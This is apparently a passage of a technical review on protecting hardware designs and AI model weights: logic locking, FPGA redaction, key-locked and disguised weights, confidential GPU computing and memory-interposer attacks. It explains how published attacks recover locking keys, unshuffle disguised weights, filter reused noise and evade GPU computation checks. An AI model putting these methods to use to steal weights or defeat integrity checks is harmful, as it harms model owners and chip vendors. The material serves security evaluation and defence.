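| Circuit | Key bits | Original area (µm²) | Universal, unrolled ten times (µm²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
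| s27 | 244 | 46 | 2,071 | 45 |
| s298 | 4,529 | 266 | 42,107 | 158 |
| s386 | 6,455 | 263 | 59,961 | 228 |
| Combined benchmark | 79,966 | 4,187 | 927,558 | 222 |

The ratios overstate how much area the lock adds, because part of the increase comes from the ten copies. If the copies account for a factor of about ten, the universal circuit multiplies the area by roughly 5 to 23. This correction is rough, and the remaining overhead is still enormous for anything but a small, especially sensitive block.

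### Redaction, a cheaper relative

Designers who want programmable hardware without that drawback use redaction. Bhandari, Moosa and colleagues (2023) describe it as removing the critical parts of a design and mapping them onto an embedded FPGA, a reconfigurable fabric inside the chip. The foundry manufactures the fabric blank, and a trusted party later loads the bitstream, the settings file that restores the missing logic.

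Masserova and colleagues explain why the security proof for universal circuits probably doesn't extend to redaction, even though redaction resembles a universal circuit on a small scale. An ordinary embedded FPGA with s programmable blocks contains a number of gates proportional to s, while Valiant showed that a universal circuit needs on the order of s log s. The FPGA's wires are also limited, so some circuits with s gates won't fit. The fabric's dimensions therefore reveal something about the design beyond its size, and the proof no longer applies. Beerel and colleagues give a similar caution about extending their theorem to redaction.

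A large enough embedded FPGA can be made universal. Masserova and colleagues place each input and gate of the hidden circuit in its own column, which takes about (n + s)²/w′ blocks for n inputs and s gates, where w′ is at most half the number of wires in each routing channel. With 1,000 inputs and gates in total and 100 wires per channel, that makes 20,000 blocks, or about twenty for each gate the designer wants to hide. In their measurements, this layout was more energy-efficient than Valiant's circuit built directly in silicon, and the advantage grew with circuit size. The team still calls the remaining overhead non-trivial.

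*FuncTeller* (Han, Shayan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the question of universality by treating the fabric as a closed box and learning what it computes from its outputs. Suppose the hidden block computes (a AND b) OR c. The input abc = 110 gives 1. Changing either a or b to 0 makes the output 0, but changing c makes no difference, so a = 1 and b = 1 are together enough to produce a 1. The same test starting from 001 shows that c = 1 is enough alone. Combining the two conditions gives the whole function. A real block has too many inputs for anyone to find every condition, so the result is an approximation.

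Han and colleagues report an average accuracy above 85% in recovering the functions of their test circuits. *ARIANNA* (2025), which presents a design tool for redaction, reports that the attack's success doesn't depend on how the fabric is configured. That makes sense, since the attack doesn't rely on the hidden block's internal structure, and for the same reason a universal circuit would offer no special protection. The attacker does need access to the block's inputs and outputs, which is easier to get when the chip exposes its internal registers.

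With 85% accuracy, a competitor can learn roughly what a block does, but a processor won't run if one of its blocks is wrong 15% of the time. MANTIS, a later machine-learning attack, recovers approximate bitstreams with error rates of 10% to 20%, according to *ARIANNA*. Other researchers have tried to recover the exact bitstream with variants of the SAT attack. According to *NuRedact* (2026), these can succeed once the attacker deals with loops in the fabric's wiring, because much of the apparent search space then disappears. A large, mostly unused fabric has a long key, but little of that key describes the hidden logic. Resistance seems to depend less on what the designer hides than on the fabric and how fully the hidden logic uses it.

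Redaction hides the function from a foundry that has only the drawings, though there is no proof of this. A determined customer can still recover an approximation of the function, which is similar to distilling an AI model.

### A contest in 2019

Most of the evidence about locks comes from papers in which one team chooses the lock, the circuits, the key length and the time limit. Tan and colleagues reviewed those choices in 2020 and found little agreement, with time limits ranging from 1,000 seconds to 48 hours. SFLL's designers used keys of only 11 to 14 bits in some of their first experiments. Researchers often had to rebuild each other's locks from incomplete descriptions, so an attack's success or failure might depend as much on how the lock was rebuilt as on the original design.

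The most popular test circuits came from a 1985 collection, whose circuits range from about 6 to 3,000 gates. Blocks that a company might want to protect can have 16,000 to 156,000. The collection is also public, and an attacker who recognises a circuit has an advantage that someone stealing an unreleased design would not have.

Tan's group responded with a contest that ran from July to November 2019. More than forty people, most of them experienced researchers, registered in 18 teams. The designers of SFLL-rem combined it with EPIC-style random key gates and applied both to circuits of 16,000 to 32,000 gates. Attackers could work with or without a program that stood in for a working chip.

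Several teams with access to such a program recovered every random key gate bit, and one did so in under a minute on the largest benchmark. No team recovered a complete SFLL-rem key, and the organisers declared that lock "unbroken". But one team, which worked from the netlist alone, produced a strange set of results. The table shows how many of the bits it reported were correct:

| Circuit | Random key gates | SFLL-rem |
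|---|---|---|
| Small | 28 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Medium | 35 of 35 | 23 of 28 |
| Large | 45 of 45 | 0 of 51 |
| Cortex-M0 processor | 66 of 66 | 8 of 27 |

Random guessing would get all 51 bits wrong about once in two quadrillion attempts, so the team had very likely found a real trace of the key and misread it. Reversing the answers would have made every bit correct. An attacker couldn't have known from the netlist whether to reverse them, since the method was mostly right on the medium circuit, but a working chip could help to decide.

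Han, Yasin and Rajendran published their attack on SFLL-rem in 2021, about a year after the contest results appeared. All three had competed as attackers. In the contest, "unbroken" meant that about three months of part-time effort had not been enough to break a scheme.

The contest also included a lock on a chip's sequence of internal states, which lets the chip work only after the user enters a secret series of inputs. This lock also ended up "unbroken", but its survival is much weaker evidence than SFLL-rem's. Only one team's results on it reached the final table, and the organisers say the research community was less familiar with such locks.

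In a side project to test whether the remaining errors would matter, one team put small blocks locked with SFLL-rem into a simulated x86 processor. They found wrong keys that still let a variety of test programs run correctly. The organisers concluded that evaluations of a lock should consider what the chip is for.

They also proposed running such contests regularly, with common computers and published code, modeled on the public competitions that the US standards agency NIST uses to choose ciphers. They left open how to decide whether a lock had passed.

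### Designers grading their own work

Work published in 2026 still follows the old habits. STREAMLOCK, presented that year, hides a chip's outputs behind a stream of bits that changes on every clock cycle. In *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), its designers tested it against an attacker who has the netlist. By reading the signals just before the hiding step, the attacker got the correct output every time without the key. This worked on all three test circuits, the smallest of which has six gates. The team deserves credit for publishing the result.

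The repair moves the hiding step to points inside the circuit and limits how many bits of the stream each clock cycle uses. Without the limit, a solver found the full 128-bit key of the largest circuit in 1.3 seconds. With a limit of seven bits per cycle, the solver never found the key and began to exceed its 60-second time limit at 12 cycles.

The experiment also stopped too early to show much. Twelve cycles at seven bits each give the solver 84 bits of evidence, too few to determine a 128-bit key, which would take at least 19 cycles. At shorter lengths, the solver quickly found keys that fit the evidence but were wrong, as expected with so few bits. The test ran for only one minute, so it can't show whether a longer run on a bigger computer would also fail.

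Tambe and colleagues do state the limits of their other result. They calculate that an attacker who doesn't know where the hiding points are would face more than 10^45 combinations, but concede that someone who knows how they chose the points could easily repeat the choice. Security analysis usually assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key, and under that assumption the large number of combinations offers no protection.

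Sorting the main claims by grade gives a short list of proofs and a longer list of locks that few people have tried to break:

| Claim | Grade | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A universal circuit's netlist reveals only the size of the design | Proved | An honest build and a key that nobody reads from the chip |
| SARLock makes the SAT attack spend exponentially many queries on the exact key | Proved | Attackers don't need the exact key |
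| A universal circuit resists someone with a working chip | Attacked and held | Nine circuits, 48 hours per attack, one small circuit broken |
| SFLL-rem keeps its key secret | Attacked and held in 2019, broken in 2021 | One contest |
| The contest's state-based lock keeps its input sequence secret | Barely attacked | One team's results |
| The repaired STREAMLOCK, the repaired SCONE and the 2026 lock by Aksoy's team resist known attacks | Not yet attacked by others | Their designers' own tests |

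Only one of the two proofs, the one for universal circuits, rules out a real attacker's whole approach. Strong logic locking went unbroken for three years before the SAT attack, and SFLL for about one year before FALL, so going unbroken for a year or two does not distinguish a lock from those that later failed.

### Rebuilding locks from their papers

Independent testing is difficult partly because few designers release their code. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LockForge* that the share of recent work on locking with public code was mostly under 10%. They built a system of AI agents that reads a paper and writes a program to apply the lock it describes.

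One language model reads the paper, lists the lock's main ideas, writes the code and runs it on test circuits. It also draws up a checklist. Two other models, which see the code and not the paper, score it against the checklist and answer true-or-false questions about how it works. The score out of ten is

10 × (0.4B + 0.3C + 0.2S + 0.1R) − P,

where B is the share of behaviour checks passed, C the share of the paper's ideas that the code contains, S the share of correct structural parts, and R whether the code runs. P is a penalty for serious omissions, so that a program can't make up for a missing core idea with good marks elsewhere. Code needs at least 8 points and at least 8 correct answers out of 10.

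Saha, Wang and colleagues tried this on ten locks, including SFLL and CAS-Lock. ChatGPT-5 wrote programs for all ten that ran correctly on at least 90% of the test circuits. DeepSeek-V3 did so for two locks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for none. A few designers had released their own code, and ChatGPT-5's versions scored about as well. The gap between these 2025 models suggests that success depended heavily on the model.

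The errors show why rebuilt code needs checking. Without the checklist, the rebuilt SFLL omitted its defining step, which strips part of the function. Weaker models replaced a more elaborate lock with ordinary random key gates. Such code still produces a locked circuit that works with the right key, so it would pass a quick test. An attack that broke the circuit would then seem to have broken the original scheme.

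The checking could also miss errors because the same model writes the code, the checklist and the true-or-false questions. An idea it overlooked in the paper could be missing from all three. A human can audit the checklists, but this step is optional. The team has released the code for all ten locks and the locked test circuits, so other researchers can look for such gaps.

LockForge shows that the rebuilt locks work as described, but it does not test whether they are secure. Saha, Wang and colleagues have not yet run the published attacks on them and list that as future work. With common code for both locks and attacks, a team could run every known attack on a new lock before publishing it, using the key lengths its designers recommend and running each attack for longer than a minute.

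## Do locks on the weights themselves hold?

Some researchers want a chip to run a model without decrypting its weights, so they have applied logic locking to the model itself. The owner alters the weights so that the model gives bad answers, distributes the altered file, and relies on a small piece of trusted hardware to compensate for the changes while the model runs. Someone who copies the file or watches most of the computation should end up with a model that doesn't work.

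Researchers have broken published schemes of both main types of weight lock. One type alters the model and adds a keyed circuit to the AI accelerator, so the model works only on chips that hold the key. The other uses an unmodified GPU and keeps the secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the computer's main processor. The TEE sends the GPU disguised weights and corrects the results.

### Flipping neurons with a key

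Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed a lock called HPNN that works much like EPIC's XOR gates. A neuron passes the sum of its weighted inputs through an activation function, which commonly replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. For selected neurons, a key bit determines whether the accelerator first flips the sign of the sum. A neuron whose sum is 3 would normally output 3, but it outputs 0 if the accelerator flips the sum to −3. The developer trains the model with the secret key, so the weights suit only an accelerator that flips the same neurons.

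HPNN's designers reported that it resisted a thief who retrains the stolen model on a little data. *Deep-Lock* (2020), which proposes a rival scheme, draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. The retrained models reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, each with ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. Those scores may be too low for a competing product, but they show that much of the model's ability survived the lock.

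*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers the key instead. It combines algebra with machine learning to work out the key in stages from a working model's outputs, and includes a procedure for checking that the extracted values are correct. One of the researchers is also an inventor of Double DIP and CycSAT.

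A logic circuit's key bit must be 0 or 1, because values in between have no meaning. With a neural network, an attacker has the advantage of being able to replace the bit with a number between −1 and 1, adjust it gradually by the method developers use to train weights, and round it at the end. Li's team later tried this on language models with HPNN-style sign flips and recovered up to 100% of the key bits for one model with four billion parameters.

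A scheme for binary neural networks, whose weights take only two values, had a similar weakness. It swaps columns of the weight matrix according to a key that the chip derives from tiny manufacturing differences. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports that an attacker can test each key bit separately, because the right guess makes the model slightly more accurate. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the key's length, so a 128-bit key would take a few hundred trials instead of 2^128. Across 100 locked models, the attack recovered 85% of the key within a couple of minutes, and the resulting models were up to 93% accurate, compared with 96% for the original.

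A locked neural network can work almost as well with 15% of its key bits wrong as with the correct key, whereas a cipher key with that many wrong bits decrypts nothing. Every correct bit improves the network a little, so an attacker can measure progress toward the full key.

### LLA and the values that matter most

Large language models tolerate even more damage. Li's team cites research in which removing a quarter of the layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered its performance only slightly. In the team's own tests on four language models, random wrong HPNN keys did little harm in most settings. Such a lock offers little protection because, as with a point-function lock, someone with a random wrong key still gets a product that mostly works.

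*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock for language models that targets a few unusually large values. Earlier research had found that suppressing six such values in Llama-7B did more harm than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each containing a feed-forward module that expands the data into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it. In one block near the start of the model, the lock takes the neurons in the expanded list that contribute most to the large values and shuffles their outputs in a secret order.

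The locked module computes

Y = σ(X W_up) R K W_down,

where X is the input, σ is the activation function, and W_up and W_down are the released weights. K is the secret shuffle, which the accelerator performs. The designers have already built the reverse shuffle into W_down, so the right key restores the original result and a wrong key scrambles it.

R is a rotation that stops an attacker from concentrating on the few neurons that matter most. Suppose four neurons output 8, 1, 1 and 0. Without the rotation, an attacker who works out where the 8 belongs has nearly repaired the model. A rotation like LLA's turns these outputs into 5, 4, 4 and 3, so all four positions matter about equally. A matching change to W_down cancels the rotation.

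The accelerator shuffles the numbers in groups of 16 with a small network of switches. One key bit sets whether each switch passes its two signals straight through or swaps them. Sixteen signals need seven layers of eight switches, or 56 key bits per group and 3.5 per neuron. A lock on 2,048 neurons therefore has 7,168 key bits, and at that size the designers put the extra computation below 0.1%. The effective key is somewhat shorter, at about 5,700 bits, because 16 numbers have only about 2^44 possible orders and many switch settings produce the same order. That is still far too long to find by searching.

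To test the lock, Li's team gave an attacker the released weights, a working model to query and two hours per run on a workstation GPU, and reported the best of three runs. They measured fidelity, the share of protected neurons that the attacker put back in the right position:

| Protected neurons | Key bits | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 896 | 86% |
| 8,192 | 28,672 | 38% |

The 0.1% overhead and the 38% fidelity belong to different settings. If the accelerator multiplies by the rotation directly, the overhead grows with the square of the number of protected neurons, so protecting 8,192 neurons could add up to sixteen times as much overhead as protecting 2,048. That would still be under 2%.

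A model with 38% fidelity, meaning that 38% of its neurons are in place, might perform well or badly, though in these tests longer keys consistently left the attacker with a worse model. Random guessing would put about one neuron in 16, or 6%, in the right place, so even against the long key the attacker learned a good deal in two hours. A thief who wanted a frontier model would spend much longer and use much better hardware. The four test models had four to eight billion parameters, so the designers are extrapolating when they expect larger models to be harder to attack.

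Li and colleagues assume that nobody can read or probe the key in the chip, which the laser experiments give reason to doubt. They also assume that the attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the accelerator, presumably because its outputs could expose the shuffle. That second assumption is hard to meet on a general-purpose AI chip, which customers buy to run models of their choice. Since each released weight file works with only one key, the owner has to prepare a separate file for each customer or use the same key for everyone and accept the risk.

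A developer can also tie a model to particular hardware without a key, for example by making it fail when someone rounds its weights to lower precision, or by making it depend on how many clock cycles a chip takes for certain arithmetic. A thief then has to adapt the model before it runs well elsewhere. The extra work deters casual copying, but a determined thief needs no secret to adapt the model.

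### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

The TEEs in phones and PCs protect data even from the machine's owner, but they are small and slow. Arm's TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory, while a single weight matrix in the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can take up 224 megabytes. Designers therefore keep the light operations inside the TEE and send the large matrix multiplications to the GPU, where the machine's owner can see everything. Some newer server GPUs have their own TEE, which makes this split unnecessary, but most devices don't have such a GPU.

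Running the model requires the product XW of an input X and the weights W. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix W̃, the GPU returns XW̃, and the TEE recovers XW from that. Adding a completely random matrix R to the weights would hide them very well, but the TEE would then have to subtract XR, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Undoing the disguise has to take much less work than computing XW, which rules out most good disguises.

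Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes and found that all of them disguise the weights with some combination of four operations:

| Operation | Change to the weights | What the GPU's owner can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | The numbers in each column |
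| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | The proportions within each column |
| Sparse mask | Changes a small share of the entries | All the other entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds noise made from a few secret directions | Everything outside those directions |

TransLinkGuard, from 2024, shuffles each layer's weights with a different secret permutation, and the TEE rearranges the data between layers so that the calculation still comes out right. A matrix with 768 columns has more than 2^6,000 possible orders, too many to try. As with a logic lock, though, an attacker may not need to try them all.

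### Matching arrows

Most companies that put a language model on a customer's device start with a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on private data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the public model's weights are close to the secret ones.

In 2025 Pengli Wang and colleagues used this to break five widely used disguises with an attack called ArrowMatch. Suppose that a public model has two columns of weights, (3, 4) and (4, −3), and that fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4) and (4, −2.9). The TEE multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, swaps them, and gives the GPU (8, −5.8) and (9.3, 12). The exposed numbers look unfamiliar, but if each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes only its length and shuffling changes only its place in the list. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when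 they are at right angles:

| Exposed column | Cosine with public column (3, 4) | Cosine with public column (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (8, −5.8) | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| (9.3, 12) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

An attacker can work out the shuffle from the table. Real columns have hundreds of entries, and unrelated arrows in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular to each other, so the correct match usually stands out. The attacker still has to estimate the lengths, which ArrowMatch does by training on answers from the protected model.

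Wang's team also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows. The TEE chooses one secret direction v and adds a different multiple of it to each column before shuffling:

exposed column = p_i w_i + q_i v,

where w_i is the secret column and p_i and q_i are secret numbers. To correct the GPU's answer, the TEE needs only the product of the input with the single vector v. According to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, this reduced ArrowMatch nearly to the level of an attacker who has no weights at all.

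Wang's team also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that each contain a small random error. Much modern cryptography depends on that problem being hard, so ArrowCloak seemed to have both good test results and a mathematical argument behind it.

### Noise from a short list

Schemes such as TransLinkGuard have to protect both the weights and the data that passes between the TEE and the GPU. An attacker who could compare the data before and after the TEE rearranged it would easily see the secret order. The TEE therefore adds random noise m to the data before the GPU multiplies it by a weight matrix, then subtracts the effect of the noise, which is m times that matrix.

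Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured how long it takes to do this properly. With fresh noise every time, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer to a short prompt. It took 3.6 seconds with a shortcut, which is to prepare about ten noise vectors in advance, store the effect of each, and mix them in new random proportions for every use.

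The mixtures look random, but they all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough of the TEE's outputs can identify that subspace and filter out everything in it, leaving the shuffled data without noise. The attack succeeded every time with ten or more samples and never with fewer. Reusing random masks is an old mistake in cryptography, since a mask is perfectly secure only if it is used once.

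Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secret order in about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 101 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter version. At 6 minutes a layer, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours on a single processor thread. The reconstructed model matched the original's score of 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system.

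Saini and colleagues got these results on a simulated system based on TransLinkGuard, to which they had added the shortcut. They argue that any such scheme would need the shortcut to run a large model at a usable speed. The attacker must also be able to send chosen inputs to the TEE, which seems realistic when the attacker owns the machine. Preparing more noise vectors only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 per layer.

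The same shortcut also undermines checks that the GPU is calculating correctly. Two other schemes, Soter and TSQP, run these checks by hiding test inputs among the real data, and they build the tests by mixing a fixed set of prepared ones. An attacker who has identified the slice these mixtures fall in can tell which inputs are tests, process them correctly and tamper with the rest.

### A mask that every column shares

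In August 2026 Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak. Their attack needs the public base model and the disguised weights, but no queries to the protected model. It works because ArrowCloak adds the same direction v to every column. The original columns point in many different directions, but the added parts all line up, so together they dominate the disguised matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds this dominant direction and so gives an estimate of v. In the three models the team measured layer by layer, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true v. Once the attacker removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, the directions of the columns match again.

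The team tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, using an image classifier, two small language models, a model that outlines objects in medical images, and two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in the right place. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The rebuilt image generators got the subject right but differed from the originals in the details. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the whole attack took under twelve seconds.

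The mathematical argument for ArrowCloak was also flawed. Wang's team had rewritten the task of recovering the weights so that it resembled learning with errors. A security proof has to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could solve learning with errors, but the rewriting shows at most the reverse, that anyone who can solve learning with errors could break ArrowCloak. It also mishandled the rounding of the weights to whole numbers, and it relied on quantities that all depend on the secret weights, whereas learning with errors requires random and independent ones. Wang's team had checked that the differences between the public and secret weights looked like suitable random errors, but Liu's team built a model whose differences followed the required bell curve and still recovered 99.9% of the column order.

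An obvious repair is to use more than one secret direction. Liu's team tested this on BERT, whose columns have 768 entries, with a task that asks whether a sentence is positive or negative:

| Secret directions | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | Extra work for the TEE, as a share of doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
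| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the attacker does no better than chance. But the TEE then does as much work as it would without the GPU, so there is no reason to use the GPU. Even at that setting, the attack recovered 99.98% of the column order, and only the values inside the columns stayed hidden.

### One attack for the whole family

Zhou and colleagues published a more general attack, Collapse, in September 2026. They proved that any efficient combination of the four operations can be written as

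W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Someone who can undo this general form can therefore undo any mixture of the four, however many times a designer applies them and in whatever order.

Collapse uses several differently disguised copies of the same weights. An attacker gets these without effort because many schemes change their secret keys regularly. This weakens the protection, because the underlying weights stay the same and the attacker can compare the copies, even though changing keys normally limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. Four copies are enough to remove the low-rank mask. The attacker then matches the columns to the public base model and finally trains on answers from the protected model, using at most 1% as much data as the owner used.

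The team tested five published disguises and their own general form on four models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. This is the average accuracy of the copies over ten combinations of model and task:

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights and Collapse | 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the disguise |
| The public base model and the same training data, but no weights | 62.5% |

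TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak were among the five. Each experiment ran only once, but the gap between the last two rows is far too large to be due to chance. The tests covered only how each scheme transforms its weights, not the complete systems. Schemes that mix whole groups of columns together, such as GroupCover, fall outside the four operations, and Zhou's team did not attack them.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that blends columns with one another and rows with one another. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy with Collapse to 62.2%, about what the attacker could get without any weights, and their prototype ran about as fast as one with ArrowCloak. However, they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, which they had designed for the older disguises, and they say they do not claim it is secure in general.

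The results also varied by task. On one image task, the attacker reached 53.4% accuracy with the disguised weights and 68.4% without them. On a sentiment task with a small Qwen language model, the weights raised accuracy from 51.2% to 66.9%. A real attacker would use the weights only when they helped, so the 62.2% average probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Since each result comes from a single run, some of the difference may be noise.

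### Models with no public relative

ArrowMatch, Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak all compare the secret model with the public one it came from. Liu and colleagues tested how much the reference model matters by attacking a fine-tuned GPT-2 with two different ones. With the public model it came from, they recovered every column's position, and the rebuilt model was 91.1% accurate. With a separately trained GPT-2 of the same shape, they recovered 0.09% of the positions, about as many as by guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.8% on a task with two possible answers.

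A company that trains a frontier model from scratch and never publishes a version of it gives attackers no such reference. These three attacks are therefore strong evidence that disguising a fine-tuned copy of an open model fails, but much weaker evidence that disguising a frontier model would fail. If an earlier version leaked, attackers could use it as a reference for later versions fine-tuned from it.

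An attacker without a public reference model could still remove part of the disguise. The attack on ArrowCloak estimates the shared mask from the disguised weights alone, and Collapse removes the low-rank mask by comparing the copies with one another. Both use the public model only afterward, to find the order and scale of the columns. A frontier model disguised this way would therefore depend on a secret shuffle and secret scaling, and these attacks don't show how well those work without a reference.

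The attack on reused noise is an exception to this argument because it needs no public model. It uses algebra to recover the secret order exactly, and it would work the same way on a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

### What an attacker gets from queries alone

Even a perfect disguise doesn't prevent distillation, because a paying customer can train an imitation on the model's answers without learning the weights. The bottom row of the Collapse table shows roughly how good the imitation is when the attacker has little data and starts from the public base model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the imitation of BERT scored 45.8% and the real model 84.7%. These figures are for simple classification tasks and very little training data. An attacker who could ask many more questions would probably get much closer.

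Imitating a model is also more expensive than copying it, because the attacker has to pay for the questions and the training. The imitation is likely to be least reliable on the kinds of question the attacker didn't ask. A company that serves its model over the internet can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious patterns. It has less control over a model on a customer's own device, where the attacker can keep asking questions for as long as the device works.

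Locks that leave most of the weights readable make imitation easier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could replace LLA's whole protected block by distillation. In one of their test models, the locked feed-forward module contains about 142 million of the eight billion weights, less than 2%. Because the attacker can already read the other weights, they would have to imitate only one block, rather than the entire model as someone who can only send questions to the company's servers must.

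## Does confidential computing avoid these failures?

The disguises for ordinary GPUs failed because the GPU had to compute on weights that its owner could see. Confidential computing gives the GPU its own trusted execution environment (TEE), so the weights need no disguise and can stay encrypted with a standard cipher until they reach the GPU's protected memory. NVIDIA first sold this feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It requires a similar feature in the computer's CPU, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

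### How encrypted weights get into a GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out the principles for a system that runs a model on someone else's machine without revealing it. With NVIDIA's hardware, the steps are roughly these:

1. The developer encrypts the weight file, stores the encrypted copy on the host machine and leaves the key with a key management service.
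2. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never gets.
3. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and agrees on fresh session keys with the virtual machine.
4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on which hardware and software are running. This is called attestation.
5. If the reports are in order, the key service releases the weight key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights, encrypts them again under a session key and passes them to the GPU.
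6. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region of its memory and computes with them there.

NVIDIA publishes few details of the GPU's part in this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and its hardware. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key, different for every GPU, into fuses on the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with a fingerprint of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Each report contains 64 fingerprints of firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with NVIDIA's list of approved values, follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

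According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the first generation, the H100, encrypts neither its on-package memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The links matter because frontier models have to be split across GPUs. An H100 of the kind Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU also does not release its session keys until the attestation checks succeed.

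Confidential computing adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero. According to the survey, chip makers achieved such low overheads partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks.

### Compared with a logic lock

The attacks on netlists don't apply to confidential computing, because a GPU's circuits don't depend on the model it runs. An attacker also can't improve a guess at the key bit by bit, as with locked neural networks, because the weights are encrypted with a public, long-tested cipher.

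A logic lock needs the same key for as long as the chip is on, but the GPU makes new session keys each time it starts. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on the H100, for different channels and directions. The GPU also numbers its encrypted messages, so an eavesdropper can't record one and send it again.

But confidential computing depends on a permanent secret in the silicon, the GPU's fused identity key. Someone who extracted that key could sign reports in the GPU's name, and the developer would have no cryptographic way to tell. NVIDIA's attacker model covers an opponent who controls the host's software, replaces the GPU's firmware or taps the link between processor and GPU, but not one who opens the chip package and probes inside. Gu and colleagues say that modern packaging makes such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They may well be right, but designers of logic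 locks also excluded probing from their attacker models, and researchers then used laser microscopes to read keys from chips whose packages left the back of the silicon exposed.

The ciphers are public, but much of the system around them is closed. Gu and colleagues read all four million or so register addresses that a host can query on an H100. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and outsiders don't know what most of those registers do. They could not assess one of the six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. On another route, the GPU encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves most of the labels around them readable. A malicious host could therefore follow which commands were running, and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large memory transfers also take measurably longer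 than small ones, which may reveal their size.

None of these findings exposes the weights, but they show that AES protects only what it encrypts.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

A server's main memory sits in modules that plug into the motherboard, so data travels between the processor and memory over wires that someone with physical access to the machine can reach. TEEs therefore encrypt the data before it leaves the processor. In 2025, researchers showed three times that the encryption in current servers is too weak to protect it.

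The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise when a value repeats. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used a stronger method, which also detected tampering and replayed data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change to deterministic encryption came as protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

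Each attack used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected systems | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Corrupted or replayed encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key |
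| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and other secrets |

Battering RAM came from a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium that had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM. SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM needed only $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but Battering RAM got past the fixes because its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts up and checks its memory, and interferes only afterwards.

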